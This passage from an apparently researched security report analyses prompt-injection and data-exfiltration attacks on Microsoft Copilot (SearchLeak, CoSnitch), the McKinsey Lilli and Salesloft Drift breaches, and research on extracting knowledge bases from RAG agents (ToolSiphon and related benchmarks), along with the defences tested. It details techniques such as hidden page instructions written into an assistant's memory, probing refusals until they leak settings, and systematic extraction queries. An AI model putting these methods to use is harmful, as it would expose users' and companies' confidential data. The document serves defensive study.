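2. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such images harmless, but it took effect only once Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, and had already requested the image.
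3. The browser could load images only from approved sites. Bing was one of them, and its image search would fetch an address that the attacker supplied, so the title reached the attacker by way of Microsoft's own servers.

In 2024, Bargury treated limits on web access, links and images as obstacles to getting data out. SearchLeak got around similar limits by using a service that Microsoft trusted because it was Microsoft's own.

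The attacker didn't need to know what was in the mailbox, because they could describe the sort of email they wanted and use Copilot to find it. Varonis says the attack could reach anything the employee could read, including files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and suggests salary details and acquisition plans as possible targets. This follows from Copilot having its user's permissions, but the attack Varonis describes step by step extracts only an email title. A title can still be harmful, because some services put a one-time login code there.

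Much of the damage from an attack like this depends on how widely the company shares its files. The attacker gets at most the files that the person who clicks can open, which may be only their own team's. But if the company has left old folders open to everyone, any employee's click exposes those folders too.

Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical. Collab365 reports that Microsoft fixed it before Varonis published and that customers didn't have to install anything. The fix closed this route, but Copilot can still search everything its user can open, and the ReLeak attacks published in December showed that researchers were still finding ways to exploit that access.

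### CoSnitch

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for more than 80 products, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. CoSnitch, which Varonis published on 18 August 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer edition. CoSnitch is easy to confuse with SearchLeak because both start with one click on a link to a Microsoft site.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot that researchers found by questioning Copilot itself. They asked how a link could make it run a request without the user pressing Enter. Copilot replied that this was impossible and gave technical reasons. The researchers turned each reason into another question, and while refusing, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that it said Microsoft had disabled. The researchers built a link with that setting, and it worked.

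Copilot's answer correctly identified a setting that existed but was wrong about whether it still worked. An attacker can't trust such an answer but can test it, as with the custom GPTs that listed their own files. A refusal that gives a reason may also reveal more than a short one.

Once the link ran, the attacker could use any service the victim had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. Varonis lists one possible use as finding out which apps and files are available. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password from a connected Gmail account. Judging by the wording, the researchers probably wrote the email themselves, so the test shows that Copilot would hand over a password but doesn't show that people commonly leave passwords in their email. The researchers got data out by having Copilot put it into a web address and then visit that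 address using its ordinary ability to summarise web pages.

CoSnitch included another flaw whose effects could continue after the click. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, instructions hidden in the page could be saved to Copilot's long-term memory of that user. They stayed there until the user found and deleted them, even if the user changed their password.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes about eight months later, on the day Varonis published its findings. Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* lists only the consumer service and personal Microsoft accounts as affected. According to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026), Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that enterprise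 customers were unaffected and nobody needed to take any action.

Varonis nevertheless presents CoSnitch as an attack that takes data "from enterprises". That phrase is misleading if it refers to Microsoft's enterprise edition. But an employee can use a personal AI assistant for work, and may connect it to an inbox or drive that contains company documents. The company's administrators would then have no list of what the assistant can read, because the employee made the connections from a personal account.

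## Two breaches: McKinsey's Lilli and Salesloft's Drift

An intruder who gets into the systems behind an AI assistant can read its data without going through the assistant. In February 2026, the security firm CodeWall reached the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, in what it describes as a test. Six months earlier, thieves had used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product from the software company Salesloft, to copy records from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The theft probably affected hundreds of companies.

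Much of what the two intruders did was ordinary database theft, and neither began by asking an agent about its sources. Some of their actions still fit the ATLAS entry on embedded knowledge.

### How CodeWall got into Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and consultants use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. Lilli is a different system from the customer service agent that Zenity imitated. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm uses Lilli, which handles over 500,000 prompts a month. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, cites nearly the same figures from McKinsey's public case studies.

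Some of Lilli's design was public too. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's technology chief, told the news site The Stack in early 2025 that the firm had processed all its knowledge into vector stores, the searchable collections that RAG systems use. Lilli searched them by meaning and by keyword, ranked and filtered the results, and cited the source documents in its answer. An attacker could have learned from the interview that Lilli's document collection was worth reaching, but not how to reach it.

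CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. He used an AI agent designed to find and exploit security flaws. CodeWall says the agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations that publish rules for security researchers, among other criteria. He said the break-in took two hours and $20 of model usage.

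McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's API, the interface other programs use to access it, open to the public. It described more than 200 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 had an SQL injection flaw, which let outsiders put database commands in their requests. SQL injection is one of the oldest kinds of flaw in web software, but this one was in a part of the request that scanning tools often don't test, and CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had missed it. CodeWall's agent made 15 attempts, learning a little more about the database query from each error message, until real data came back.

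None of this involved Lilli's language model. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, described the flaws to The Stack's readers as "classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system".

### What CodeWall could reach

CodeWall lists the material in and around the database:

| Material | CodeWall's count | What it could tell an outsider |
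|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | What clients are planning and what McKinsey advises |
| Files | 728,000 | Clients and projects, if only from the file names |
| Document passages prepared for retrieval | 3.68 million | McKinsey's research and methods, and where it stores the originals |
| Model configurations, with system prompts | 95 | Lilli's instructions, restrictions and choice of models |
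| AI assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | Which teams use AI, and for what |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Whom to approach with a fraudulent email |

The chats were probably the most dangerous data exposed. Consultants use Lilli to discuss strategy, finances and mergers, and the database held their messages in plain text. A rival firm could learn what McKinsey was recommending to a client and offer something cheaper. A criminal could buy shares before a takeover became public, or blackmail the client. CodeWall also combined the injection with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories, which would show what each person was working on.

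A competitor would have more use for the document passages. CodeWall describes them as decades of McKinsey's research, and McKinsey had already extracted the text and split it into chunks. Anyone who copied the chunks could load them into their own RAG system with little work. The chunks also came with storage paths and file details that would point to the confidential originals.

The system prompts would show a competitor how McKinsey had set up its assistant, which would be useful, but a competitor could imitate the setup fairly easily without them. A criminal would be more interested in changing the prompts. According to CodeWall, they were in the same database, and the flaw allowed an intruder to write to it as well as read it. An intruder could have instructed Lilli to give subtly bad financial advice or to include confidential details in its answers. Promptfoo adds that editing a document's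 metadata could change what the system retrieves. The effect could resemble that of Zenity's false bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but one edit to a shared prompt might affect every consultant who used Lilli.

CodeWall doesn't report changing any prompts. Rai refers to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall reports finding 95 model configurations and doesn't say it could edit all of them.

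Nobody outside the two companies can confirm these counts, but they are plausible. At 500,000 prompts a month, Lilli would have received about 15 million in two and a half years, or 30 million messages including its replies. CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million is higher but of the same order of magnitude. Lilli searches at least 100,000 documents, so the document passages would average at most 37 per document, which is reasonable for long reports. The 57,000 accounts outnumber McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees, so some may belong to former employees.

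The file counts are harder to reconcile because CodeWall doesn't explain how far the 728,000 files in the table overlap with the 1.1 million it says passed through outside AI services.

### What CodeWall actually read

McKinsey confirmed the flaw but disputes the impression CodeWall's account gives. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, says the firm fixed the problem within hours. The firm's investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorized party.

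The two accounts can both be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), an independent commentary, distinguishes between data an intruder could reach, data they opened and data they took. CodeWall mostly describes what it could reach, whereas McKinsey's statement covers what someone opened. The commentary notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so its totals might count database rows rather than records it retrieved. It also questions CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", since that depends on whether McKinsey's database records such changes.

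CodeWall must have read some data, because it reports that live data came back, including an employee's identifier. It says it opened only what it needed to confirm each flaw and measure the effects. McKinsey's statement doesn't contradict CodeWall's account, because it covers only client information, not employees' search histories, McKinsey's own research or Lilli's prompts. The statement does suggest that CodeWall opened few chats, if any, since anyone who read many of them would probably come across client information. But an investigation can fail to find evidence of access because the logs are incomplete, and McKinsey doesn't describe its logs.

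The clearest disagreement is about whether the contents of the 728,000 files were exposed. CodeWall lists the files by type, including 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets, and says there was a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look. The Financial Times describes the discovery as a list of file names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall said its agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems. Neither side has shown publicly whether the download addresses would have worked for a stranger. Until one of them does, it is safest to assume that the names were exposed and to treat exposure of the contents as uncertain.

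Other records of the breach add little independent support. The AI Incident Database lists it as a real case of unauthorised access (*Incident 1412*), but the entry's only report is CodeWall's own post. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing to a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, though it hasn't publicly endorsed them. CodeWall had a commercial reason to emphasise the scale of its discovery, since it used the post to seek early customers.

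CodeWall found the flaw on 28 February and emailed McKinsey the next day. CodeWall says McKinsey closed every unprotected endpoint on 2 March and took the public documentation offline. CodeWall published a week later. According to the independent commentary, this was too short a time to establish whether anyone else had used the flaw. That concern seems fair, since the system had been running for more than two years.

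### How thieves got Drift's tokens

Companies use Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and can connect it to their sales and support systems. Cloudflare used it to let visitors get in touch, and connected it to the Salesforce account where Cloudflare keeps customer support records. Drift held an OAuth token for each such connection.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, to investigate the theft. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page for customers that includes Mandiant's findings, says the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and looked for secrets, then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The later summary of the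 finished investigation mentions stolen code and GitHub access tokens, but it doesn't explain how the intruder got in either.

One company's security failure therefore exposed data at many others, even though their own systems were working normally. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report for Google that the thieves took large amounts of data from numerous Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They stress that Salesforce itself had no flaw; it accepted the tokens because they were valid.

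Google's report does not include the number of companies that lost data. In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, some of which may have lost no data. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025), but that count leaves out any that kept quiet. Cloudflare's estimate of "hundreds" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

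Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues corrected this, reporting that the thieves had also stolen tokens for the Drift Email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one email account had been exposed, which a check of Salesforce alone would have missed.

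### How the thieves surveyed Cloudflare's data

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of what the thieves did with its token. They logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August and, one second later, requested a list of every type of record in it. The next day they repeated this, looked up how Cloudflare structures its support cases, and ran a broad search of them.

On 14 August the attackers spent hours studying Cloudflare's Salesforce account. They counted its customer accounts, contacts and users, and looked at how Cloudflare's staff assign and pass on cases. They also confirmed that the system was live, which would have ruled out a test sandbox like the one Zenity used. Finally, they checked how much data Salesforce would let them request.

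After a break of about two days, the attackers returned on 16 August and counted Cloudflare's support cases. On 17 August they logged in from a different server, counted the cases again, and copied their text in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

Google saw thieves count records at other companies too. Cloudflare thinks they wanted to know the size of the data and the limits they had to stay within to avoid detection. They could also have used the final count to check whether their copy was complete. A failed or unusually large request might alert someone before they have the data, so a person using a stolen token has good reason to plan the export carefully.

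The survey also exposed some data. Cloudflare says the thieves' search of its support cases on 13 August, four days before the main export, returned one of the larger early responses. Its timeline also includes a request for the names and contact details of up to 20 active users, though Cloudflare says elsewhere that the thieves accessed only support cases. Twenty work addresses matter much less than the full text of the cases, but the request shows how easily surveying a database turns into collecting its data.

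Cloudflare did not know about this at the time. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after the export, and told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August.

### What the thieves wanted from support cases

Old support tickets can be worth stealing because customers who need help often paste in logs and settings, and sometimes a working key. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves' main aim was to collect credentials. The thieves searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data.

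The thieves may also have searched for credentials before exporting anything. Clari/Salesloft gives an example in which they looked through support cases for patterns typical of secrets while the data was still in Salesforce.

Cloudflare searched the text stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any. Its search tools looked for Cloudflare's own secrets, but customers may have pasted in credentials for other companies' services, which Cloudflare could not cancel. It therefore advised customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared with its support team.

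The thieves may have intended to use such credentials to get into other systems. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers. It was no longer valid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but thinks it could have come from another company that used Drift. If so, the thieves were already using one victim's data to try to get into someone else's systems.

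The stolen data led from one source to the next. The intruder took code from GitHub before entering Drift's systems, and that code may have helped them get in. They then used tokens stolen from Drift to access customers' Salesforce accounts, where support cases contained credentials for further systems. Neither Google nor Cloudflare reports a further break-in using those credentials, but the intruder could keep copies and try them later.

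### Where agent discovery ends and data theft begins

MITRE also counts reading an agent's settings as discovery, so it doesn't matter that neither intruder questioned an agent. A more useful test is whether the intruder learned what an agent was connected to, or only learned about a database that an agent happened to use. On that test, the main steps divide as follows:

| Step | Best description |
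|---|---|
| Reading Lilli's configurations and prompts | Discovery of an agent's configuration, and of embedded knowledge where they name a source |
| Listing Lilli's files and document stores | Discovery of embedded knowledge |
| Reading Lilli's document passages | Database theft |
| Reading consultants' chats | Database theft |
| Taking Drift's tokens | Credential theft, which also reveals Drift's connections |
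| Listing and counting records in Salesforce | Ordinary study of a database before a theft |
| Copying the support cases and searching them for keys | Data theft |

Lilli is the better example of embedded knowledge. The file names, storage paths and list of document stores would show an intruder what McKinsey's assistants could search, even if the intruder opened no documents. Zenity learned a file's name first and then requested the contents, whereas CodeWall learned these things after breaking into the database, so they did not help it get in.

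Lilli's document passages are a less obvious case because they are exactly the material that a RAG system gives its model. But MITRE defines collecting RAG data as prompting the AI service to retrieve it, and CodeWall went directly to the database. The distinction is only one of method. McKinsey would lose as much through the database, and perhaps more, since a thief could copy passages in bulk without thinking of questions to retrieve them.

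The theft of Drift's tokens most closely matches the technique MITRE calls Credentials from AI Agent Configuration. A working token for a company's Salesforce account also shows that Drift could reach that account, so stealing one is a limited form of discovery. According to published reports, the tokens were in Drift's AWS environment, but the reports don't specify whether they were in anything that would normally count as an agent's configuration. Reading Drift's settings page, which lists each customer's connections, would clearly count as discovering embedded knowledge, but neither Google nor Salesloft reports that the thieves opened it.

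The survey of Salesforce is the hardest step to classify. Including it under MITRE's phrase "mapping what knowledge an agent has access to" seems too broad, although the literal wording might cover it, since the thieves did map a source that Drift could access. They studied Salesforce itself, and would have learned the same things with a token from a calendar program that had equal access. Nothing suggests that they cared what Drift did for Cloudflare. If their survey counted, so would the early stages of almost any database theft from a company that had connected an agent to the database.

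Counting the Salesforce survey would also support raising the ATLAS rating of Embedded Knowledge from "Demonstrated" to "Realized", but the survey is not evidence that criminals are questioning agents or reading their settings.

Both breaches are still worth studying for people who run agents, because ordinary requirements of an AI product made each break-in more valuable. McKinsey had gathered research, chats and prompts in one place so that Lilli could work well, and Drift needed standing access to its customers' systems. Cloudflare had installed Drift so that website visitors could contact the company, but Drift's token could also read the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Cloudflare doesn't explain why a contact tool needed that access.

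The distinction also matters when investigating a suspected breach, because an assistant's own logs may not record a database theft. Cloudflare found its evidence in the records of logins and data requests to Salesforce.

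## Experiments on rebuilding a knowledge base from an agent's answers

An outsider may be able to copy most of a small knowledge base by asking an agent questions and saving the answers. In August 2026, researchers reported recovering about three-quarters of the records behind an agent's tool this way. They did not break into a database, as the intruders at McKinsey and Salesloft did, or rely on a service that mistakenly sent out whole files, as OpenAI's did with custom GPTs.

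This would count as collection under ATLAS, but the experiment also shows how much discovery helps, which Zenity's attack on Copilot Studio did not show. The researchers ran the same attack with and without information about the agent's other tools.

### Coverage and fidelity

Researchers judge a rebuilt knowledge base by its coverage, which is the share of the source records that the attacker recovered, and its fidelity, which is how closely the recovered text matches the originals. An attacker who recovers only a one-line summary of every record has high coverage but low fidelity.

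Suppose a shop's agent answers questions from ten refund rules, and an attacker pieces together eight rules from its answers. Six match different rules among the ten, one repeats a rule the attacker already had, and the model made one up. Coverage is six out of ten, or 60%, because the repeat and the made-up rule don't count.

To measure fidelity, the researcher compares each of the eight with the original it most resembles and averages the scores. If the six matches score 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the repeat scores 0.8 and the invented one scores 0.1, the total is 6.0 and fidelity is 6.0 ÷ 8, or 75%.

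The usual score for text is ROUGE-L. It is twice the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. If the original is "Refunds over $200 need a manager's approval" and the copy is "Refunds over $200 need approval", the series has five words and the texts have seven and five, so the score is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83.

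A copy with the full wording but "$500" instead of "$200" would score higher, at 12 ÷ 14, or 0.86, even though the rule is now wrong. A good fidelity score therefore doesn't guarantee that the details are right. Researchers often add a second score for similarity of meaning, but that can also miss a changed number.

### Two obstacles for the attacker

In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can only chat with an agent and read its final answers. The attacker can't see the agent's instructions, tool calls or search results, and doesn't bypass any access controls. The attacker knows roughly what the target tool is for, such as searching past medical consultations, because the agent's public description may mention it, but doesn't know the tool's exact name or how to call it.

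In most earlier experiments on RAG, the attacker's question went straight to the search. An agent decides what to do with the question first, and this creates two obstacles:

- It may choose another tool. A question about refunds might go to a product FAQ instead of the refund policy, or the agent might combine the two.
- It may shorten the question before searching. If the agent reduces a detailed account of someone's symptoms to "headache", many different questions will bring back the same few records.

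The ToolSiphon attack tailors the wording of its requests to the target tool and uses details from each answer to retrieve further records.

### How much the attack recovered

The researchers tested three types of tool, each with two public datasets. The RAG tools searched medical consultations and sentences from financial news. The database tools looked up marketing emails and Pokémon, and the search engine tools covered Chinese statutes and documents from research on gender bias. Each source held 200 records, and the attacker could send 200 requests. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had ten tools. One was the target, two did related jobs, and seven did unrelated ones.

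| Average over six datasets | Attacker knew what the other tools did | Attacker did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 74.3% | 66.3% |
| Fidelity, by text | 83.2% | 76.7% |
| Fidelity, by meaning | 90.2% | 85.5% |

Knowing about the other tools therefore increased coverage by eight percentage points, or 16 records out of 200. The advantage was fairly small because an attacker without this information can guess what other tools such an agent is likely to have, and a rough guess seems to be enough. Hiding the agent's tool list would make this attack somewhat less effective, but the attacker would still get about two-thirds of the records.

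The attacker knew what the target tool did in both cases, so the eight-point difference doesn't measure the value of knowing the whole configuration. Another test suggests that knowing what the tool did mattered more. When the researchers shortened the target's description or made it less accurate for an attacker who had only that description, average coverage on three datasets fell by as much as 13 points, from 65.3% to 52.3%. Even then the attacker had some idea of what the tool was for, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do without knowing that the source existed.

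With full information, the attacker recovered 82% of the medical consultations and 74% of the statutes, but only 59% of the marketing emails. The agent's rewording probably reduced recovery more with a database tool, which needs more exact search terms than a RAG tool.

With the attack limited to 200 requests, coverage held steady as the researchers increased the source from 200 to 500 records, then gradually fell as they increased it to 1,000. The attack kept finding new records up to its last request, whereas the strongest rival method found few new records after its first 50 to 70 requests.

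To calculate these figures, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each record had been recovered. It checked whether the recovered text described the same record and kept its main information. Three people then labelled 400 of its decisions. By their labels, the model had recognised 98.3% of the true recoveries and wrongly accepted 2.4% of the failures, so the coverage figures seem reliable.

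### What ordinary questions reveal

ToolSiphon's requests look like a user's, but a typical user wouldn't ask them. To see how much difference this makes, Zang and colleagues also asked the same agent ordinary medical questions, some generated by a language model and others taken from two public collections, HealthQA and the more expert MedQA.

With 200 ordinary questions, coverage was between 21% and 41%, depending on the collection, and with 1,000 it was between 33% and 53%. Text fidelity stayed between 13% and 22%, compared with 87% for the attack with full information.

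Someone who asks only what a patient or medical student might ask can therefore learn something from a large share of the records, but gets hardly any of them in their original form. This may be enough to do harm if the records contain a short secret, such as a planned merger. It would be much less useful to a competitor who wants to copy the collection and build a rival product. The competitor has to ask more systematically, which a defender has some chance of noticing.

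Telling the agent to hand over everything also recovered little. The agent may still choose the wrong tool, and a search tool normally returns only a few records at a time, no matter how many the user asks for.

### Defences against the attack

The researchers tried five defences. The table gives coverage for an attacker who knew what the other tools did, where the paper states it.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
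|---|---|---|
| None | | Medical 82%, emails 59%, statutes 74% |
| Keyword filter | Blocks requests with words such as "copy" or "repeat" | Medical 77%, emails 58% |
| Intent detector | Has another model look for attempts to extract the source | Better than the keyword filter, but much still leaked |
| Protective instructions | Tell the agent to refuse such attempts | Medical 58%, emails 42%, statutes 63% |
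| Noise in retrieval | Randomly alters what a RAG tool returns | Less leaked, but ordinary answers may get worse |
| Output filter | Looks for text copied from the source | Less leaked, but paraphrases got through |

Protective instructions worked best of the defences that suit every type of tool, and they add almost no overhead, so they are worth having. Even with them, the attacker recovered more than half of the medical records and statutes.

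The filters all examined one request or answer at a time, and each of ToolSiphon's requests could pass for a customer's. The attempt to copy the source shows only across many requests, so a defence would have to track what each user has already received.

The researchers then built private agents on three commercial platforms (OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify) and gave the agents protective instructions. The attack recovered less on GPTs for some datasets and generally more on Coze and Dify, but no platform stopped it.

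Permissions on individual records had a much clearer effect. The researchers divided three of the sources into tiers for Normal, Plus and Pro members, and had the tool's software check the user's tier before returning anything. The attacker recovered none of the records above their tier, but still recovered an average of 68.6% of those within it. The agent never received the forbidden records, so the attacker could not talk it into revealing them.

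Many tools apparently lack restrictions on particular records, fields or users. Zang and colleagues had a language model read the documentation of 4,626 tools that provide information, and the documentation for 56.2% of them described no such restrictions. Documentation can leave things out, so they also had a model inspect the code of 735 official Dify plugins, and found no such restrictions in 76.2%. Some of the services behind those plugins may enforce their own limits.

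Replacing one of the two related tools with a tool that did the same job as the target but held different records cut average coverage on three datasets from 72% to 42%. Replacing both cut it to 23%. The attacker could no longer direct requests to one particular source or tell which source an answer came from. The change protects the target only if the attacker wants that source specifically. A competitor who wants any good medical records could keep the answers from all three tools.

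### Attacks that demand a copy

Attackers have an easier task when the system has no agent and searches for whatever they type. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, February 2026) compared six attacks on such systems under the same conditions. The knowledge bases held medical consultations, emails from the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and information about Pokémon.

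Five of the attacks used prompts explicitly instructing the model to reproduce what it had retrieved. The sixth, IKEA, used natural-sounding questions and relied on the model's answers to them.

The benchmark's retrieval score is the number of distinct passages an attack retrieved divided by the total it retrieved, including repeats, so it does not measure how much of the store the attack covered. If 100 questions bring back five passages each, and 300 of those 500 passages are distinct, the score is 60%, whether the store holds 300 passages or 300,000. The scores can rank the six attacks against one another, but they are not comparable to ToolSiphon's 74.3%.

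| Attack | What its questions consist of | No defence | With a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Text computed to reach new parts of the store | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| RandEmb | Text computed to reach random points | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | Passages built on earlier results | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Natural-sounding questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| RandToken | Random fragments of words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
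| RandText | Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

An ordinary RAG system always returns its best few matches, even for gibberish. A similarity threshold makes it ignore passages that don't resemble the question closely enough. DGEA's computed text is close to gibberish, so the threshold removed most of the passages it had retrieved, and the attack dropped from first place to third. IKEA rose from fourth to first because its questions were about subjects in the knowledge base. Its score also increased, probably because the threshold reduced the number of passages in the score's denominator.

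Qi and colleagues found that a strict enough threshold stopped nearly every attack, including IKEA, but it also kept the system from finding many of the passages that honest users needed.

DGEA's lead also depended on the attacker and the target using the same embedding model, the software that turns text into vectors. The attacker needs one to compute DGEA's text, and DGEA did much worse when the two models differed. IKEA and CopyBreak worked about equally well either way. An outsider often won't know which model a company uses, so this is another case where knowing the configuration helps the attacker.

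The other defences had different weaknesses. A model that screened incoming questions rejected most attempts that openly asked for copies, but let IKEA's questions through. Telling the answering model to summarise its sources greatly reduced copying. In a test on Vietnamese medical questions, for example, it cut the text similarity of RandToken's results from 100% to about 4%.

Even without any defence, IKEA copied very little of the Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, with a text similarity below 2%. Zang and colleagues, by contrast, found a text fidelity of about 50% for an adapted version of IKEA. Much of the difference probably comes from the measurement. Qi and colleagues compared IKEA's whole answer with all the retrieved passages joined together, so a short answer drawn from several long passages would score badly even if it were accurate. Zang and colleagues split each answer into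 records and compared each record with its closest match.

The benchmark also tested SAGE, which rewrites the whole store in advance so that the model can't copy the original wording. It was the most effective of the defences that work on what the model says. Qi and colleagues estimate that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days, which they consider impractical for large collections. The cost seems modest for a company that values its documents, but the delay is more of a problem, especially if the documents change often. Rewriting also keeps the facts, so it is less effective at protecting secrets than at protecting an author's wording.

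*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage closer to ToolSiphon's. Its attack, which openly demands copies, was tested on five RAG systems with 1,000 documents each and recovered between 68.5% and 96.9% of the documents using 1,000 or 2,000 questions. ToolSiphon used one request per record and SNAPRAG one or two per document, so they were about equally efficient, even though ToolSiphon had to work through an agent and could not ask for copies outright.

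Coşğun and colleagues attacked systems that ran on small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. These may obey such demands more readily than the models behind commercial agents. A safety filter that checked both questions and answers helped only in some cases. It blocked 41% of the questions on one system and 1% on another, and coverage with the filter on ranged from 50.7% to 96.3%.

### Testing for a single document

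In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn only whether a particular document is in a store. The attacker normally has the document already and asks the system about details that would be hard to guess. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when it can retrieve the document. In ATLAS terms, this is discovery on the smallest scale, because the attacker learns that the document is in the store but nothing new about its contents.

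Confirming that a document is in an agent's knowledge base can do damage even if it reveals nothing else. Suppose a manager has been padding expense claims at a company whose internal assistant can search the fraud team's case folder. The manager has copies of the claims and already knows what they say. But if the assistant can answer detailed questions about one of them, the manager learns that an investigation has started and may destroy evidence. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a patient's record and a contract, whose presence in a particular system may be confidential.

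Two studies from May 2026 measured how reliably a system's answers reveal whether a document is in its store. Nguyen and colleagues asked five open questions about each document and checked whether the document supported the answers. In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) gave the system a 28-question exam on each document and marked its answers. Both studies used the same three public collections of medical and scientific papers, with 1,000 test documents in the store and 1,000 outside it.

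An attacker can find more of the documents in the store by accepting more false alarms, meaning documents they wrongly believe are there.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per document | 5 | 28 |
| Stored documents found with 1% false alarms | 31% to 91% | 91% to 99.8% |
| Stored documents found with 5% false alarms | 45% to 97% | 98.5% to 100% |

The ranges cover different collections and language models. The exam looks far better, but it asked more than five times as many questions, and the two teams used partly different models. Results for an older method called IA show how much such differences can matter. In most of Guan and colleagues' tests, IA found over half of the stored documents with a 1% false alarm rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which limited it to five yes-or-no questions instead of its usual 30 or so, it nearly always found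 none. Five questions give only a few possible scores, so there may have been no cutoff that stored documents reached and 99% of the others did not.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can mislead an attacker who tests many documents. Suppose they test 10,000 documents, ten of which are in the store, using a method that detects 90% of stored documents. They will find nine of the ten but also get about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of the positive results will be right. The manager with the expense claims is in a much stronger position because they are testing a handful of documents they already have reason to worry about.

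These questions are hard to block. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a detector, caught only about 6% of their questions. Another detector, Mirabel, caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. In Guan and colleagues' tests, three guard models let through at least 99.7% of the exam questions, which isn't surprising, since the questions look like reading comprehension.

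The attacker may not need the exact text either. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studied a related kind of system, which retrieves worked examples for the model to follow. Its attacks often still worked when the attacker had only a paraphrase. The paper also adapted a defence that combines the answers to several prompts, which substantially reduced leakage from one of the two attacks.

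### Was the recovered text secret?

All these experiments used public or specially prepared data, which is the responsible choice. But when the model may have been trained on the same text, an answer that matches a record in the store might have come from its training data instead.

Harry Potter is the clearest case of text that a model can reproduce from memory. *RECAP* (2025) describes extracting about 3,000 passages of the first book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 without a document store. Models may also have memorized the Enron emails, which are in the Pile, a well-known public training collection. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) used the emails to study memory alone in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*. They gave three older models a store that contained none of the target addresses or telephone numbers, and the models still produced some of them.

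Khaderi and colleagues also had to deal with the opposite error. They excluded between 29% and 53% of the apparent matches in their main experiment because the matching text was already in what they had supplied to the model. A study that doesn't separate the two sources can easily attribute material to the wrong one.

The possibility that the model recalled records from its training matters less for the benchmark's retrieval scores, which count what the search returned before the model wrote anything, but it could matter for coverage. Zang and colleagues' test of membership tiers measures the effect of memory, although they did not design it for that purpose. The records above the attacker's tier came from the same public datasets as the rest, so the model was just as likely to have seen them in training, yet the attack recovered none of them. The recovered medical, email and statute records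 therefore almost certainly came from the store. The tier test did not include the Pokémon data, where memory seems most likely to have helped.

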